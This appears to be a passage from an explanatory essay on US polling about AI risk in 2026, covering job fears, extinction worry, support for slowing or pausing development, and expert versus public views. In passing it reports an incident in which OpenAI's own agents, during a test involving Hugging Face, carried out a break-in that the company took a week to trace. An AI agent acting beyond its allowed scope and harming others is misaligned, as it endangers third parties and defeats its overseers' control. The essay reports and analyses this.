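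It is unclear why opinion changed in the earlier year, but worry about jobs was probably part of the reason. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent over the same months. The share who had used AI to research a topic also rose, from 37 to 51 per cent, which doesn't fit the idea that familiarity makes people calmer. Chapman's survey is more consistent with that idea, since 46 per cent of weekly users feared that AI would harm politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. But this is only a correlation, as Gazzetta notes, and people who dislike AI have less reason to use it.

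The Reuters/Ipsos figure rose 3 points from August to September, to its highest level since the pollsters first asked the question in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's was similar, the two combine to give a margin of about 4.2 points for the difference between the polls (the square root of 3² + 3²), which is larger than the rise. The rise may be real, but chance could easily have produced it.

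Pew's figure of 52 per cent, reported in TechSpot's *Pew survey*, is the same as in August 2023. Americans reached that level of general concern three years before the break-in, around the time chatbots and extinction warnings first became common.

General unease and fear of extinction may move separately. In February 2023, Monmouth University found that a little over half of Americans worried that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In 2026, Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent were worried about human survival. The pollsters asked different questions, but the gap is large enough that fear of extinction may well have grown. That growth could have happened at any point in the three and a half years between the polls. Even a rise within the summer of 2026 could be due either to the incidents or to the resignation at Anthropic and the calls for a slowdown, which came after the incidents but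 before the September polls. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news about those calls.

A panel, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, would give a better answer. In June and July, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked its panel questions about AI that it had also asked in February and March. The last interviews ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. If Annenberg asks the same people these questions again, it will have an unusually good baseline.

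### People who misuse AI, and AI that acts alone

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more. Fifty-two per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Two per cent volunteered that neither would happen.

As with other forced-choice questions, the majority who chose misuse did not necessarily dismiss loss of control. Most people in the same poll were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, so many of those who put misuse first must also worry about AI itself.

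Misuse is a sensible first concern because people have met fraudsters, know what they want, and already receive AI-written scams by email. An agent that acts against its owner's wishes is much less familiar, and before July 2026 hardly anyone outside the field could have named one. Answers such as "just switch it off" also work less well against misuse, because a criminal who controls the machine does not want to turn it off.

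The two dangers in the question are also hard to separate. At Hugging Face, no person intended the attack, but people had chosen the test, given the agents an almost impossible task and left a connection open. A respondent could reasonably describe that as autonomous agents doing harm or as people being careless with AI, but carelessness was not one of the choices.

### Slowing down and stopping

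Most Americans want slower development, but the number who want it stopped depends on what else they can choose:

| Poll | Most restrictive answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | Pause development: 48% | Continue: 31% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until safety can be evaluated: 30% | Slow down: 47% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down is good: 55% | Slowing down is bad: 13% |
| Live Science readers, 2025 | Stop now: 46% | Delay until safeguards exist: 30% |

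The *Politico* poll did not offer slowing down as an answer, so some people who wanted AI companies to go more slowly probably chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four answers, and 30 per cent of respondents chose a stop that would last only until somebody could evaluate the systems, much as aviation authorities ground a type of aircraft until engineers have found a fault. The CBS poll likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

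In the Associated Press poll, 64 per cent thought that AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right, and 8 per cent thought it too slow. Support for slowing down may be so broad because people can arrive at it from worry about jobs, electricity prices or schools, as well as from fear of extinction. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota who talked to the Associated Press about the poll, put the loss of jobs first. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night. He also brought up *The Terminator*, and thought that "people relate to that".

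Theusch, a truck driver, used the film to explain why people take the danger of AI seriously. This doesn't fit the usual claim that films lead people to laugh at the danger, but one person's answers can't show how common his view is.

### AI experts and the public

AI experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public, though mostly about matters other than extinction. Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who worked on AI and had taken part in conferences on it for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Fifty-six per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. Forty-seven per cent were more excited than concerned, compared with 11 per cent of the public.

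The gap between experts and the public is widest on subjects where knowledge of AI is only part of what matters, so knowing what the experts know might not make people worry less. A quarter of the experts were very worried about job losses, compared with more than half of the public. An engineer understands better than a clerk what the software can do, but not necessarily whether the clerk's employer will keep her on. About three-quarters of the experts expected to benefit from AI personally, compared with about a quarter of the public, and both groups could be right about themselves.

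The gap nearly disappears on regulation of AI, which more than half of each group worried would not go far enough. Pew conducted its interviews between August and October 2024, so the survey didn't capture how experts reacted to the incidents of 2026. Experts can also be optimistic about AI and still want regulation because they fear the worst case. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a median chance of 5 per cent to extinction or a similar outcome.

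### Who dismisses the danger now

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. More recently, he has accused AI's opponents of spreading propaganda.

Propaganda is a weak explanation for the state of opinion, although he has a point about campaigners' methods. Campaigners do test which messages alarm people most, as Trippenbach and colleagues and Engagious did, and some recommend leading with jobs and children partly to win support for rules against other dangers. But in the experiments, single texts moved people only modestly, and messages about extinction appealed least. Opponents of stricter rules also spend money on persuasion. In 2025 technology investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, launched a political fund with more than $100 million to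 support candidates who favour lighter rules. And some of the best-known warnings in 2026 came from the heads of AI companies, who are unlikely to be spreading propaganda against AI.

AI leaders' warnings of human extinction might instead be advertising, as Brian Merchant argued in 2023. In the *Politico* poll, about half believed that the leaders meant what they said, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet in Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in AI leaders. People who distrust these leaders may still believe one who admits that his product is dangerous, because they wouldn't expect him to.

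President Donald Trump, the most powerful person to dismiss the warnings, has called them a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH. A hoax is a deliberate deception of the public. It is hard to argue that the break-in was one, because the victim reported it before the company responsible did, and outside investigators then examined the records. Predictions of extinction may be wrong, but no evidence has emerged that the people who make them are lying.

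According to Axios, Trump also said in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A determined president could order a company to stop, but only once he knew that something was wrong, and OpenAI itself took until a week after the peak of the attack to discover that its own agents were responsible. The president would face Wiener's problem of knowing when to turn the machine off. Trump has since held up what he called a "constitution", a document signed by technology leaders under which they will police themselves. The public wants more than that. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91 per cent thought it important that the country establish guardrails, and 86 per cent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if development slowed.

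Public opinion can't settle whether Trump is right, and he has a better argument than the claim that the danger is a hoax. He fears that China will gain the advantage if the United States slows down and China doesn't. Here he doesn't deny the danger but ranks it below another one, much as Ruth ranks it below her rent. The argument is strong on misuse, because an enemy with better AI could do great harm, but much weaker on loss of control. A system that its makers can't direct or stop is no use to them as a weapon, whichever country they live in, and haste makes such a system more likely. Americans seem to find this persuasive. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23 per cent disagreed.

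His own voters evidently don't take their opinion of AI entirely from him. Sixty per cent of them saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and they were divided on a pause, with 44 per cent wanting one and 40 per cent wanting to continue.

Some people now don't dispute the warning but set it aside because they think it has come too late. Commenters on Live Science wrote this in 2025, and Theusch said of AI a year later, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". That is nearly true for a single truck driver. Nobody can make researchers forget how to build AI, and no country can stop all the others by itself.

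But the same was true of nuclear weapons, and governments could still guard the uranium. They could likewise control access to the chips that the most capable AI needs. Fatalism does harm before governments get as far as acting, because worried voters who believe nothing can be done don't ask for anything, and in effect tell politicians that they need not try.
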